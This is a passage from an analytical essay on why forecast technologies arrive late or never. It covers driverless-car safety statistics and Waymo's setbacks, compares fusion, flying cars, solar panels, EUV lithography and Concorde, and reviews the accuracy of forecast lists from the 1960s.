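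Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, did worse. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In 2019 he promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis during 2020, and in January 2022 he said he would be shocked if Tesla's software did not become safer than a human driver that year. Between the first and last of these forecasts, his predicted date moved back five years in just over six years, a slip rate of about 0.8. His short-range forecasts slipped too. In October 2025 he said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double the existing fleet, to about 60.

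Brooks keeps a table of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and by his count none had come true even late. Unlike Pinker's list, this set of forecasts dates from before anyone knew the outcomes. Brooks may have judged some of the forecasts too strictly, because he does not call a robotaxi service driverless if it uses remote helpers.

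His explanation is that people mix up the speeds at which new research ideas appear, hype builds, a technology is deployed at scale, and the technology eventually changes the whole economy. The farthest distance a car drove in the desert races rose from seven miles to 132 in nineteen months, which was the speed of research. An executive who expected driverless cars on every street a few years later was assuming that deployment would be as fast, but deployment depends on factories, permits and the rare situations that no race includes.

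### The last failures take the longest

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI for about five years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride in a Google car around 2014. That was six years before Waymo opened to the public. He explained the gap by counting nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each further nine cuts failures by a factor of ten and, in his experience, takes about as much work as the one before:

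work = work per nine × log₁₀(starting failure rate ÷ target failure rate)

The best driverless vehicle of 2004 failed after about seven miles. By the IIHS figures, human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash serious enough to report to the police about once every 250,000 miles. Matching that rate takes four and a half tenfold improvements, and matching the human rate of one death per 92 million miles takes seven.

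Karpathy recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines of reliability in his time there. At that pace, four and a half nines would take eight to eleven years, and seven would take twelve to eighteen. Counting from 2004, the work would end between 2012 and 2022, a range that includes Waymo's opening in 2020. This is weak evidence, because the pace is one engineer's recollection and getting stuck in a desert is a different kind of failure from a crash. But the rule does explain why early rides misled people. A car that fails once every 100 miles has a 90% chance of completing a ten-mile trip without a failure, so its passenger usually can't tell it from a car that fails once every million miles.

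The rule may even be too optimistic, because rare failures are hard to find. Finding a fault that appears once in a million miles takes about a million miles of driving, and finding the next one may take ten million. Engineers can simulate some of those miles, but only with situations they have thought of or already met.

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said the company had been aiming for them since 2009 and called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. In May 2026 Waymo stopped the rides because its cars had been driving into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the fault, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction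 zone incidents*. It resumed the rides at the end of July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, as *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported. Nobody was hurt at the construction zone, but on 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market that had them, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

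Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had passed school buses that had their stop signs out. In May 2026 it paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia because its cars were entering flooded streets. Floodwater washed one car off the road in San Antonio.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Even a car that has reached human safety is hard to recognize, because human drivers kill people so rarely per mile. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how much driving a test would take. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has the same death rate, r, then its chance of covering m miles without a death is:

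chance of no deaths = e^(−r × m)

That chance falls to 5% when r × m is about 3, so:

m = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) = about 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. No company could do this much testing before launching a service, so somebody had to let the cars carry passengers before anyone knew their death rate, the most important safety figure.

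Waymo has now driven about the required distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove away. Waymo's car does not seem to have been at fault, but the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths the driver could not have prevented, so a fair test has to count this one. With only that death on its record, Waymo would need 435 million miles, which it would pass in the spring of 2027 at its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

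The test would still be rough, because the 1.09 figure covers every kind of American road, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets in places with little snow.

### Injuries and ordinary crashes

Crashes that injure people are much more common than deaths, so they allow an earlier comparison with human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury (82% fewer) and 55 fewer with a serious injury or a death (95% fewer). These figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,030 over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

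Waymo chose the human figures used in the comparison. It raises the human injury rate because people fail to report some crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own. Clubic gives this correction as 32%. If that is the share of injury crashes that go unreported, Waymo would still have about 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers without the correction. The result has also held up as the service grew. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for human drivers, or 85% fewer, when Waymo had driven only 7 million miles.

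The best independent check is the IIHS study, which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It excludes duplicate reports and incidents too minor for most people to report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The 68% figure is based on only 64 crashes and varies by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. No one can repeat the study for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

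Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo's cars are new and full of expensive sensors, while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. This is a good objection to claims about how well the software drives, and it suggests that Waymo's lead would be smaller against sober drivers in new cars. It matters less to pedestrians, who share the road with the cars and drivers already on it. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall safety figures don't capture traffic jams and odd failures. The freeway ban supports his point, since a fleet that causes few injuries can still repeatedly drive into roadworks.

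### Waymo's growth and its losses

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It has over 4,000 cars, so each gives about 18 rides a day. Most of the business is in California, where Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Using the same official data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo drove 18% more miles in the state in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and that its cars had no passenger for almost half the distance. The freeway pause probably explains some of this, and Waymo may also have been moving cars into new areas.

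Waymo's service does not yet make a profit. At the start of 2026 Brooks put its revenue at about $350 million a year, or roughly $17 a ride at the 400,000 weekly rides that Waymo reported in February. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, groups it with several smaller ventures. Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) reports that the group took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's share of the loss. Investors can evidently wait, because Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

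### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese services

General Motors' Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not open with regulators about the incident. General Motors suspended the service that autumn and closed it in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) described sceptics as vindicated because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, however, and Waymo kept operating. Its rides soon rose tenfold, which a forecaster who judged driverless cars by Cruise's failure would not have expected.

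Amazon's Zoox builds cars without steering wheels. At the start of 2026 it was still giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied.

Brooks wrote in early 2025 that the success of driverless cars in the United States depended only on Waymo and Zoox. In January 2026 he dismissed Tesla's service, which still put an employee in the front passenger seat, as a facade. Tesla's expansion since then has weakened that judgment. The company now gives driverless rides in Texas and Florida, and its registered autonomous fleet in Texas grew from 42 cars in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Registrations don't show how many cars are carrying passengers, and Tesla's claim that its robotaxis have injured nobody comes from its own website.

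Brooks also doubted that Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, would ever enter service. Tesla launched it in Austin in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that federal safety regulators opened an investigation a day after the launch.

In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several large cities. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, not far below Waymo's average of 290,000 for that year.

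### Does remote help disqualify Waymo?

In 2018 Brooks forecast that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" such a service, eight years early. But he did not count the forecast as wrong, because the cars rely on remote staff in situations they can't handle, and he says they are less flexible than a human driver about where they stop, rarely dropping him right at his house.

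Brooks saw a Waymo get stuck outside his home in November 2025. It tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back, and each time Brooks walked toward the car to make it move away. Eventually it turned round and left, and he inferred that a remote worker had told it to.

A power cut on 20 December 2025 showed the same weakness across San Francisco. A substation fire put out the traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late and the waiting cars blocked junctions. GSMinfo, summarizing a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and about 60 cars that people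 had to move by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo paused the service and later changed the software so that its cars would cross dark junctions more decisively.

Waymo says its cars have no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely", and Kusano and colleagues use the same words. On this account, remote workers answer queries from a car but do not steer it. IIHS accepts the industry's classification of Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means they can do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions. Brooks argues that Level 4 was supposed to mean a car that never needed a human to get it out of trouble. In calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" to protect his forecasts, and pointed out that Waymo's test cars had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement of the automation in 2024.

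That figure does not settle the argument, since a car can request remote assistance without disengaging. Brooks says people believe that the cars need help every few miles. The California data in Hubbard's article show a much lower rate, with 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The two estimates may measure different things, because the official count would not include requests made while a car is still moving.

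The count, which works out at about 73 stops an hour across California, also gives a rough idea of the labour involved. If each stop took a remote worker 20 minutes, which is probably an overestimate, about 24 people would be busy at any moment. Covering the same miles at an average of 15 miles per hour would take about 1,000 human drivers. Waymo also pays people to clean and charge the cars, and gig workers get around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Even so, the software does nearly all of the driving. The average can be misleading, because the power cut showed that hundreds of cars can need help at once in an emergency, when police and firefighters have no time to move them.

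Driverless taxis exist, since passengers pay for rides with nobody in the driver's seat, but the cars' use of remote help is a good reason to say that the executives of 2017 did not deliver what they had promised. Brooks's method of scoring also favours him, because most of his forecasts are of the form "no earlier than" and remain correct if the technology never arrives. His forecast for a taxi service in a restricted part of a single city had been met by Waymo by 2024, except for his complaint about drop-off points. His forecast about wider use looks stronger. He said in 2018 that such taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 markets in a year to prove him wrong.

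Driverless taxis are a commercial product on city streets in parts of the United States and China. Waymo also briefly offered them on American freeways but withdrew that service in November 2026. A privately owned car that can drive itself anywhere in any weather has not reached the demonstration stage, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says no such vehicle exists.

Mass use is still far off. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, or one mile in every 15,000 that Americans drive. If its mileage grew tenfold every two years, as its rides did between 2024 and 2026, it would reach 1% of American driving in four to five years. If its mileage grew 50% a year, as its rides in California have recently, that would take about twelve years.

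## What separated the technologies that arrived from those still delayed

All five technologies missed their early dates, so missed dates can't explain why solar panels and EUV lithography arrived while fusion power and flying cars have not. The table compares them on six features that might explain the difference. Its entries are judgments made with knowledge of which technologies arrived.

| Feature | Fusion power | Flying cars | Solar panels | EUV lithography | Driverless cars |
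|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome by late 2026 | Delayed | Delayed | Arrived | Arrived | Partly arrived |
| One trial of a new version | Billions of dollars, about a decade | One prototype, sometimes a dead pilot | A few cells, weeks | A machine every three or four years, parts sooner | New software, days at first |
| Could imperfect versions be sold? | No | Yes, to very few people | Yes | Yes, for testing | Not for the first decade |
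| Reliability needed before use | High | Very high | Low | Low for testing, high in a factory | Very high |
| Existing alternative | Strong | Strong | Strong on the grid, weak off it | Strong but near its limit | Strong |
| Effort | Rose, fell, rose again | Small until air taxis | Grew with sales | Grew as chipmakers paid | Grew |
| Legal permission | Needed | Needed twice, for road and air | Little | Little | Needed, state by state |

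### How soon developers can try again

A solar researcher can make and test a new cell in weeks, but physicists can take years to build a new tokamak before they can test it. Commonwealth Fusion Systems was founded in 2018, according to Fortune (2026), and expects to switch on its SPARC tokamak in 2027, so its first full trial will have taken nine years to prepare. If each trial of a technology cut its cost by a fifth, a tenfold reduction would take about ten trials. That would take ninety years at one trial every nine years, but less than a year at one a month. Builders surely learn more from a tokamak than from a solar cell, but they would have to learn about a hundred times as much to make up the difference.

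Fusion's own record supports this explanation. At NIF, researchers can change the fuel capsule from one experiment to the next, and the best Q rose from 0.03 in 2017 to 4.13 in 2025. Tokamak researchers need a bigger machine to beat their 1995 record for the triple product, and they are still waiting for it. Because both groups work on the same reaction, comparing them is fairer than comparing fusion with solar panels.

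A long trial also leaves more time for something outside the project to go wrong. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, gives the example of Monju, a Japanese reactor, in his 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, quoted at length in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Construction lasted from 1986 to 1995, and a fire shut the plant almost immediately afterward. The plant was still not in full operation in 2011, when the Fukushima disaster turned the public against nuclear power, and the government abandoned the plant in 2016. Fusion research had a similar problem when oil became cheap in the 1980s.

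EUV lithography is harder to explain this way. New versions of ASML's machine came three or four years apart and were very expensive. But Cymer could run a light source without a chip factory around it, and chipmakers could test masks and chemicals on slow machines in the meantime. A report by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, finds that technologies can improve faster if engineers can upgrade one part without changing the others. EUV only partly fits that description. ASML's Jos Benschop recalled that results from one part kept changing the rest.

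A small team could build a prototype flying car, and several did, but ninety years after the AC-35 almost nobody owns one. The trials cost little money, but people died in them, and both Ford and Convair gave up after crashes. Taylor completed his trials and had a certified aircraft by 1956, so something other than the trials stopped him.

### Complexity and customization

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt try to explain why some technologies get cheaper faster than others as production grows. They reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies. There were 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020). Malhotra and Schmidt sorted them by design complexity and need for customization. Design complexity depends on how many parts a technology has and how strongly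 the parts affect one another. Need for customization is how much the design must change from one place to the next. Each feature has three levels, giving a grid of nine squares.

In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with Roberts, Schmidt suggested judging a technology's complexity by asking whether changing one part would mean changing many others. A phone works with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with much longer blades may fall apart. Solar panels are simple and look much the same in India and Switzerland. Nuclear power stations are complex and vary more from site to site. Engineers can't fully simulate one, so they learn by running it, and they can apply what they learn only when somebody orders another. If the next site needs a different design, part of what they learned is useless there.

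Schmidt described newer work, unpublished at the time, suggesting that fast learning requires a fairly complicated manufacturing process as well as a simple product. Making a stone axe takes perhaps five steps, which leaves little to improve, while making a solar panel takes hundreds.

People who estimate the cost of fusion power tend to assume that it will fall with experience as solar's has, though a fusion power station would presumably supply the grid alongside fission. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) collects cost figures from 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024. For magnetic machines, the average construction cost falls from about $12,600 per kilowatt for the first plant to about $6,100 for the tenth. Ten plants are 3.3 doublings, so the implied learning rate, the fall in cost with each doubling, is almost 20%. Fission's rate has historically been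 between 2% and 15%, and in some programmes costs rose. At rates of 2% to 15%, the tenth fusion plant would cost between $7,300 and $11,800 per kilowatt. The studies may be slightly less optimistic than this suggests, because the average for first plants includes ITER, an unusually expensive experiment.

Under Malhotra and Schmidt's scheme, EUV lithography machines should not have become cheap, because they are extremely complex. Their price rose at least sixfold between 2001 and 2010, but they arrived anyway because chipmakers were willing to pay. The scheme predicts how fast costs fall once production is under way, not whether a technology arrives.

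The same distinction matters for flying cars. Schmidt puts ordinary cars at the middle level of complexity, and a factory could make identical flying cars, so their cost should fall reasonably fast as more are built. Wilson (2023) similarly argues in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* that all products with small, cheap units spread and improve faster than large ones. But only about six Aerocars were built, which is fewer than three doublings of production, so even at solar's learning rate the last would have cost more than half as much as the first.

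Placing technologies on the grid also requires judgment, and Malhotra and Schmidt themselves ask researchers to find a systematic, replicable way to do it. Schmidt thinks the grid can distinguish a learning rate of 10% or 12% from one of 20% or 25%, but not 12% from 15%. Hindsight also makes it easier to classify solar panels as simple, because their price has already fallen by a factor of several hundred.

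### What cost overruns can predict

Flyvbjerg has collected costs and schedules for more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their deadline, and strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* puts the mean overrun at 62%. Average overruns vary widely by project type. *How big energy projects get done* gives 120% for nuclear plants, 75% for hydroelectric dams, 16% for fossil-fuel plants, 13% for wind power and 1% for solar. Researchers at Boston University found a similar pattern in a separate set of 662 energy projects. Hurley reports that nuclear plants went 102.5% over budget on average, while solar projects often cost less than expected.

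Flyvbjerg's explanation resembles Malhotra and Schmidt's. Building a nuclear plant quickly, running it for a while and then changing the design would be too expensive and dangerous, so the builders have to get it right the first time, usually with little experience. A solar farm, by contrast, repeats the same small unit thousands of times.

Solar farms are also small, which could partly explain their good record. The Boston researchers found a much higher risk of overruns for projects above 1,561 MW, and in an earlier study that Grist summarized, the average solar project was 39 MW and the average nuclear plant 987 MW. But size can't be the whole explanation, because dams in that study averaged 1,865 MW, and dams have smaller overruns than nuclear plants.

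Software is a harder case for Flyvbjerg's argument, because programmers can change it and try again within hours. According to Percival, only about 41% of the 5,360 information technology projects in Flyvbjerg's data went over budget, which is one of the better records. But 18% went more than half over budget, and their average overrun was about 450%. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compare 23 types of project using a number called α, which measures how quickly extreme overruns become rare:

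chance of an overrun larger than x = (m ÷ x)^α, for any x above a threshold m

If α is 1, overruns twice as large are half as common. Each doubling in size then adds as much to the average as the one before, so the average has no limit. Information technology was the only project type with an α of 1 or less. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that one-off designs and hasty decisions are the cause, though their data can't prove it. If they are right, being able to change a product quickly does little to prevent extreme overruns when every product is new.

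These figures are less useful for predicting whether a technology will arrive. Flyvbjerg counts only completed projects and measures overruns from the final decision to build, so solar's 1% overrun describes projects using panels that already worked. The people who developed those panels missed their 1985 price target by a factor of almost five. Nuclear fission has one of the worst overrun records in the data, yet it still supplies nearly a tenth of the world's electricity.

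### Who pays for an early version

Solar panels and early EUV machines found customers while they were still expensive because some buyers needed an alternative to the existing technology, even if others did not. Satellites and remote buoys had no grid connection, and chipmakers could see the older lithography approaching its limit.

Fusion has had no such customer for most of its history, because electricity from a fusion plant would be the same as any other electricity. In Böhnlein and colleagues' simulations, the median cost of power is $207 per megawatt-hour from the first magnetic plant and about $115 from the tenth. Power from new solar plants averaged $44 in 2025. That comparison is unfair to fusion because solar plants produce nothing at night, but a buyer who wants steady power can also choose gas, fission or batteries. Microsoft's agreement with Helion suggests that, if Helion can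 supply early fusion power, some companies may now pay for it.

The Aerocar shows that permission to sell an imperfect version of a technology isn't enough for it to be widely adopted. Regulators certified Taylor's design, but too few people preferred it to a separate light aircraft and car.

Driverless cars are the hardest case for this explanation. Human drivers are a strong alternative, and Google, rather than customers, paid for more than a decade of work before its service opened to the public. A rich sponsor can't be the whole explanation, because governments have funded fusion for seventy years. Google's engineers could also change their software and test it in the car again within days, and they knew that people already paid for taxis.

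### Money, permission and reliability

Fusion, solar and EUV all lost government money, and advocates of fusion blame the cuts for its delay. But buyers in other countries kept the solar industry growing after the American cuts, and Intel and its partners took over the EUV work, while hardly anyone else had a reason to pay for fusion. The amount of effort put into a technology therefore depends partly on whether it has customers and partly on its progress, since investors prefer things that seem to be working. This makes effort a poor independent predictor of which technologies arrive.

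The histories don't support the need for legal permission as the main cause of delay, although it separates the four clear cases perfectly. Solar panels and EUV machines needed little permission, while flying cars and fusion plants need a good deal. But no fusion company has had a working power station waiting for a licence, and few people bought the Aerocar after it was certified. Driverless taxis needed permission and got it. Regulators do affect where and how fast a technology spreads, as when California closed its freeways to Waymo's cars.

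The need for reliability explains much of the delay to driverless cars, because finding rare faults takes millions of miles of driving. It also makes flying cars difficult, since a failed engine can kill the people on board. It explains less of why EUV lithography arrived and fusion power hasn't, because breakdowns in either would mainly cost money, and both need to run most of the time to pay for themselves. The important difference was that chipmakers could prepare for the next EUV machine by using one that often broke down, whereas a power company has little use for a reactor that doesn't produce power.

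### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. Its engineers had solved the technical problems, regulators had certified it, and two airlines flew passengers on it from 1976 to 2003. No other supersonic airliner has replaced it.

Concorde's only advantage over subsonic airliners was its speed. It carried about 100 people and burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It lacked the range to cross the Pacific nonstop. The United States banned supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out many of the most valuable routes. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde the same year, and only British Airways and Air France ended up flying it, with seven aircraft each.

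Concorde had real customers, and British Airways made an operating profit on it for much of its life. But the British and French governments had paid for its development, and fourteen aircraft could never earn that money back, let alone fund a successor. Solar panels were also too expensive for most buyers at first, but each round of sales made the next panels cheaper and brought in new buyers. Concorde's makers stopped production before anything similar could happen. A better aircraft might have avoided this problem, but by 2003 no manufacturer had thought it worth the money to try.

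### How easily five cases fit a story

With so few cases, a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome can easily look like the cause. Suppose someone labels the four clear cases "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. The labels will separate solar and EUV from fusion and flying cars two times in sixteen, once with "yes" for the successes and once with "no". For six unrelated features, the chance that at least one separates the cases perfectly is:

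1 − (7/8)⁶ = 55%

A feature that matches failure counts as much as one that matches success, because it is easy to invent a reason for either. If strong competition went with failure, one could say that it took away customers, and if it went with success, that it forced developers to improve. The six features in the table are not independent, and their labels are less arbitrary than coin tosses, but the person choosing the labels knows the outcomes, which could bias the choice. Legal permission looks like a feature that matches the outcomes by chance.

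The choice of cases also matters, because all five were picked with their outcomes known. X-ray lithography failed even though it had much the same customers as EUV, and they were worried about the same limit. If it had been one of the five, the argument that early customers matter would look weaker.

The individual histories are therefore more useful than the pattern across the table. NIF's gain rose when researchers could vary their experiments, the solar industry survived cuts because it had other buyers, and Taylor stopped for lack of orders. These examples suggest three questions to ask about a new technology before anyone knows how it will turn out.

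One difference was whether developers could test an improvement to the failing part without rebuilding the whole machine. They could with solar cells in 1975 and driverless cars in 2009, but with tokamaks they mostly couldn't and still can't. Being able to test this way doesn't guarantee success, since developers of flying cars could do it too.

**Does the existing alternative serve anyone so badly that they will pay for an early version?** The Coast Guard bought solar power for its buoys in the 1970s, but too few people ordered Taylor's flying car in the 1950s. In 2005 it was less clear whether chipmakers would need EUV, because engineers kept extending the older method. A generous sponsor can stand in for customers, but only while the sponsor stays interested.

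**Will the first sales help pay for a better or cheaper version?** By 1973, three years before Concorde carried a paying passenger, its sales looked unlikely to do so. The answer for driverless taxis is still unknown because Waymo's fares don't yet cover its costs.

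## How often forecast technologies arrive, and what a missed date implies

The joke about fusion puts AI in a class of technologies that never arrive. As with Pinker's list, people chose the members of this class because they had failed to arrive, so its base rate of zero can't show whether AI belongs there. People stop listing a technology once it arrives, as they did with electric rocket propulsion.

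A list of successes has the opposite fault, because anyone who used it as a reference class would conclude that forecasters are nearly always right. Kiplinger's *Our Greatest Tech Forecasts of the Last 90 Years*, for example, collects predictions from the publisher's own newsletter, such as one from January 1993 that cable television would have up to 500 channels in 1995.

A fair estimate needs a list that somebody drew up before anyone knew the outcomes. Forecasters in the 1960s left two long ones.

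### RAND's panels of 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer asked experts to predict when developments in fields such as automation, space travel and weapons would happen. They approached about 150 people for the RAND Corporation, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it.

The experts were in six panels and answered questionnaires instead of meeting. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. Between rounds, the organizers reported the group's answers and asked people who disagreed with the majority for their reasons. RAND had designed this procedure, called the Delphi method, to keep forceful speakers from swaying everyone else. For each development, the organizers worked out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance of happening, then took the median of those years.

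Two of the panels forecast the technologies that sceptics compare, one covering fusion and the other AI. The science panel's median date for controlled fusion power was 1986, and the middle half of its answers ran from 1980 to 2000. The automation panel's median date for a machine that could score above 150 on standard IQ tests was 1990, and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. Neither existed in 2000. Fusion forecasts from the years just before 2023 cluster around 2040, so the forecast date has slipped about 54 years in 58, a slip rate of 0.93 years per year.

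Gordon and Helmer also combined the median forecasts into a picture of 1984. It included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, none of which has happened yet. It also included a worldwide satellite relay system, which existed by 1984. Automatic translation and libraries that find and copy documents by machine were in the picture too, but they became common much later.

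A missed median date is weak evidence by itself, because the forecaster gave even odds that it would be missed. The spread of the answers is more informative. When the median forecast was 30 years ahead, the middle half of the answers typically ran from 20 to 50 years. Three panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident the technology would arrive, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year. For fusion, the median forecast in 1964 was 1986, so the same ratio puts the 90% year at about 2004. An expert with typical views in 1964 therefore had little reason to change them when fusion had not arrived by 1986, but good reason to do so by 2004.

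The forecast dates deserve only limited weight. Over three rounds of questions, which took about four months, the median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983. The organizers had reworded the question along the way, and they admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. When they repeated a question, the spread of answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. But the experts had seen one another's answers by then, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

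### One hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges with scientific backgrounds rate how well each forecast had turned out. They used a five-point scale, described in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016). Forecasts that had come true scored 1 if the prediction was remarkable and 2 if it was good. A score of 3 meant "not yet", 4 meant wrong, and 5 meant so wrong that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

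Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields and found that those about computers and communication were about 80% correct, so the rest must have averaged less than 45%. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation, which the list included twice, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributes the success of the better fields to steady technical trends and falling costs, which let more people experiment and so kept the trends going. Solar panels later followed much the same course.

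The 45% figure depends on a strict pass mark. If seven judges gave a forecast 2 and the eighth gave it 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. One dissenter could therefore fail a forecast that came true but impressed nobody. The judges also differed greatly over how many of the innovations had occurred, and disagreed most about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. They thought some of the failed forecasts might still come true, so the 55% that failed is not the share of technologies that will never arrive.

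Kahn and Wiener were much too confident, even if the scoring was harsh. They wrote that for each innovation a responsible person could be found who thought it very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser concludes that they probably didn't mean anything weaker, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would have bet at even odds "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred were more likely than that.

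Slightly under half of the innovations that two prominent forecasters called very likely within 33 years arrived on time. The 80% figure for computing technologies may be less relevant to human-level AI than it seems, because several of the best-rated forecasts, such as the one for business computers, were about making existing products cheaper and more common. Human-level AI had not reached the demonstration stage.

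One early AI forecast did very well by extending a measured trend. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, and the extended line passed the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year a computer beat him. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with most AI forecasts, which were about general machine intelligence. Chess players have a rating system, but nobody had a comparable measure of progress towards general intelligence. The chess forecast is famous because it came true, so it can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

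### Forecasts that needed more energy

J. Storrs Hall, an advocate of flying cars, looked at which predictions from the 1950s and 1960s had failed. In a summary of *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he says he expected hits and misses to be scattered at random but found a stark pattern, which he links to energy. By his account, the energy available to each American grew 2% a year from the country's founding until the 1970s, then stopped growing. Another fifty years of that growth would have given each American about 2.7 times as much energy. Hall argues that forecasters had counted on this growth, so the technologies that needed it failed to appear, while money and talent moved into fields such as computing that didn't need it.

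Albright's results partly support him, since computing and communication did best, and the RAND panels' Moon base would have needed a great deal of energy. But human hibernation, among the worst failures on the Kahn and Wiener list, would need very little. RAND's science panel expected general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases by 1994, and a shortage of energy isn't what prevented it. Energy use per person may also have stopped rising partly because people didn't want the machines that would have used more of it, as Taylor found when he tried to sell the Aerocar.

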